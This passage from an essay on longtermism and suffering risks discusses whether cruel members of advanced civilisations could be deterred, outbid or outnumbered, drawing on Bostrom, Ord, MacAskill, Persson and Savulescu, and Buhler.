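The threat of punishment would stop many sadists, especially those with other pleasures to lose. It wouldn't stop everyone, and Bostrom argues that if a technology is destructive enough, deterrence is inadequate even when the police are certain to catch every offender, so they would have to intervene before the crime.

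Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device around their neck with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious, and the officer can send a drone or a police unit. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1 per cent of the world's income. An advanced civilisation could probably afford much more thorough monitoring.

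But a system able to stop every private sadist would be extremely dangerous if a sadist took control of it. Bostrom accepts that such surveillance could have serious downsides, though he says almost nothing about them in the paper. In his imaginary system, software and people watch the officers for abuse, but this monitoring would help only as long as the ruler wanted it to.

Surveillance would also have to be local, because police in another solar system would learn of a crime years late and need years more to get there. They would have no reason to go unless the law protected humans. Bostrom has in mind actions that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose, such as destroying a city, but cruelty to a distant and powerless species might not provoke such strong opposition.

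Political rivals within the civilisation could sometimes protect humans without caring about them. Althaus and Baumann observe that political competition often exposes a candidate's past misconduct. A faction could likewise discredit its opponents by publicising what they had done to humans, if enough of the civilisation's members would disapprove. But fierce competition may also favour the most ruthless candidates, so it could also help cruel members gain power.

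### Would anyone come to the rescue?

In an online discussion of sadistic aliens, one participant suggested a kinder civilisation could save us. If there is even one other civilisation in the observable universe, they argued, there should be several more, and some may object to torture wherever it happens. The other participant doubted that these civilisations would find out. The sadists might hide the Earth, or the benevolent aliens might never come close enough to notice us.

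The second participant also wondered whether there might be only one other civilisation. The first replied that if our nearest neighbour were a billion light-years away in one direction, we should expect others at similar distances in the opposite direction, to each side, above and below. That would make at least seven civilisations, including ours.

This reply assumes that civilisations are common enough to have a typical spacing. Suppose instead that the number of others follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for independent events, with mean λ. If at least one exists, the chance that there are two or more is

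(1 − e^(−λ) − λe^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ)).

For λ = 5 this is 97 per cent, but for λ = 0.1 it is only 5 per cent. Finding one civilisation would favour higher values of λ but wouldn't rule out low ones.

Distance is a more serious problem, because help from a billion light-years away would arrive at least two billion years after our suffering began. Baum and colleagues include rescue by a second civilisation among their scenarios but call it rather unlikely. They also mention the idea that aliens might surround the Earth with a virtual planetarium that showed humans an empty universe. A civilisation that could build one could probably also hide the Earth from everyone else.

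Anyone simulated inside a computer would be even harder to find, and only someone in the same world as the computer could help them. Other members of the cruel minority's own civilisation would be much more likely to rescue the victims, since they would be closer and might already know what was happening.

### Paying the cruel to leave us alone

Members who cared about humans could also offer sadists something the sadists wanted more than our suffering. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) shows how people with different moral views can make exchanges that each side considers an improvement. In its example, a vegetarian named Victoria could pay other people to stop eating meat, and some would find a vegetarian diet easy enough that they would accept a fairly small sum.

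A sadist and the other members of its civilisation can make a deal if the least it would accept to leave humans alone is less than the most they would give. If the sadist would accept as little as 3 units of resources and the others would give up to 50, for example, any amount in between leaves both sides better off by their own standards. Such deals might often be possible, because tormenting humans would be a minor interest for many sadists and a rich civilisation could offer a lot.

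The two sides might not need to exchange money. Ord imagines two colleagues who each plan to give $1,000 to opposing gun control campaigns. They agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead, because their original donations would have cancelled out. Sadists and their opponents could similarly put their resources into something they both liked instead of fighting each other.

A retributivist might refuse any payment, because accepting it would feel like taking a bribe to let a criminal go. Payment also creates an incentive to threaten. Members who had never wanted to hurt humans could say that they did, or make themselves want to, and then demand payment. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as ordinary bargaining over gains from trade. One difference is whether the person being paid would have hurt anyone if nobody could pay, which could be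 hard to check.

Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that some groups could threaten to produce things others regard as bad unless they were given more resources. If they carried out some of these threats, the future might end up worse than nothing. Effective policing would stop them from doing so, so others would mainly have to pay where they could not prevent the harm, which is also where extortion would work best. A ruler who already owned everything would have nothing to gain from a deal.

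### Are the best futures likelier than the worst?

The philosopher William MacAskill gives a more general reason for optimism in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He argues that people sometimes do things just because they are good, but rarely just because they are bad. Even the worst atrocities have mostly been side effects or means to other ends, and some sadistic acts may have been partly about keeping power or showing status. He concludes that the best possible future, which he calls "eutopia", is much more likely than the worst, "anti-eutopia".

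If this is right, many members of an advanced civilisation might work towards the best future and very few towards the worst, but the best future could still be unlikely. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill estimates that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is only 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be, up from his earlier estimate of below 1 per cent. *Convergence and Compromise* also argues that people who start with similar values could move far apart once they can alter their own minds. The more varied a civilisation's members become, the more likely some of them will be cruel.

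Persson and Savulescu, in *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024), accept that people are rarely cruel for its own sake but object that harming is much easier than helping. Anyone with a car could kill many people today by driving into a crowd, but few of us could save as many. Very bad futures could therefore happen by accident, or as a side effect of people pursuing small benefits for themselves and their families. The objection is mainly about carelessness and selfishness, but it also applies to a cruel minority, because one sadist might be able to undo the work of many kind people.

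Retribution is a harder case for MacAskill's argument. Retributivists punish because they believe punishment is good, so a strong desire to do good could make them more dangerous. Retributive attitudes appear throughout history, so the Center on Long-Term Risk doubts that they are an accident and thinks they are relatively likely to persist. In the survey by Althaus and co-authors, a sizeable minority wanted some punishment to be eternal.

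Even if the worst futures are unlikely, they may be so bad that they still matter more. MacAskill accepts that the worst possible experiences are much worse than the best ones are good. Suppose, for illustration, that the best future has a 10 per cent chance and a value of 1, and the worst has a 0.1 per cent chance and a value of −200. The best is then a hundred times as likely, but together they contribute

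0.1 × 1 − 0.001 × 200 = −0.1

to the expected value of the future. On some moral views that the Center describes, no amount of happiness can make up for certain kinds of suffering, so making the best future likelier could never compensate for any chance of the worst. *Critique of MacAskill’s “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* complains that the book never asks whether anything good can outweigh extreme suffering.

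These points about intensity affect how much we should worry about a cruel future, but they don't make one more likely. MacAskill's argument is still a good reason to think few agents would want suffering for its own sake. It is much less reassuring about agents who consider suffering just, or about a society in which one cruel member could take control.

### Could trying to reduce sadism backfire?

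Buhler warns in *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* that trying to reduce the share of sadists, or to keep them out of power, might not help. Campaigning against sadism, or even studying it, could draw attention to ideas that encourage it. Hardly anyone is likely to create vast amounts of suffering out of sadism anyway, so the publicity could inspire more cases than it prevents. On the other hand, it might convince people that sadism is horrible and help those with sadistic tendencies to overcome them. Buhler doesn't know which effect would be larger, and suggests looking for historical data on whether sadism and similar traits became more or less common as they became better known.

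Even a successful effort to reduce sadism could increase total suffering. Sadistic agents may have traits that make them worse at surviving or keeping control of their future. If kinder and steadier agents took their place, more of them might last long enough to spread through space, where they would have more opportunities to fight one another. For example, ten sadistic factions might wipe themselves out on one planet, while ten ordinary ones might survive to fight a much larger war across many planets. Buhler adds that there may be other harmful effects nobody has thought of, and that we can't ignore them just because they are unknown.
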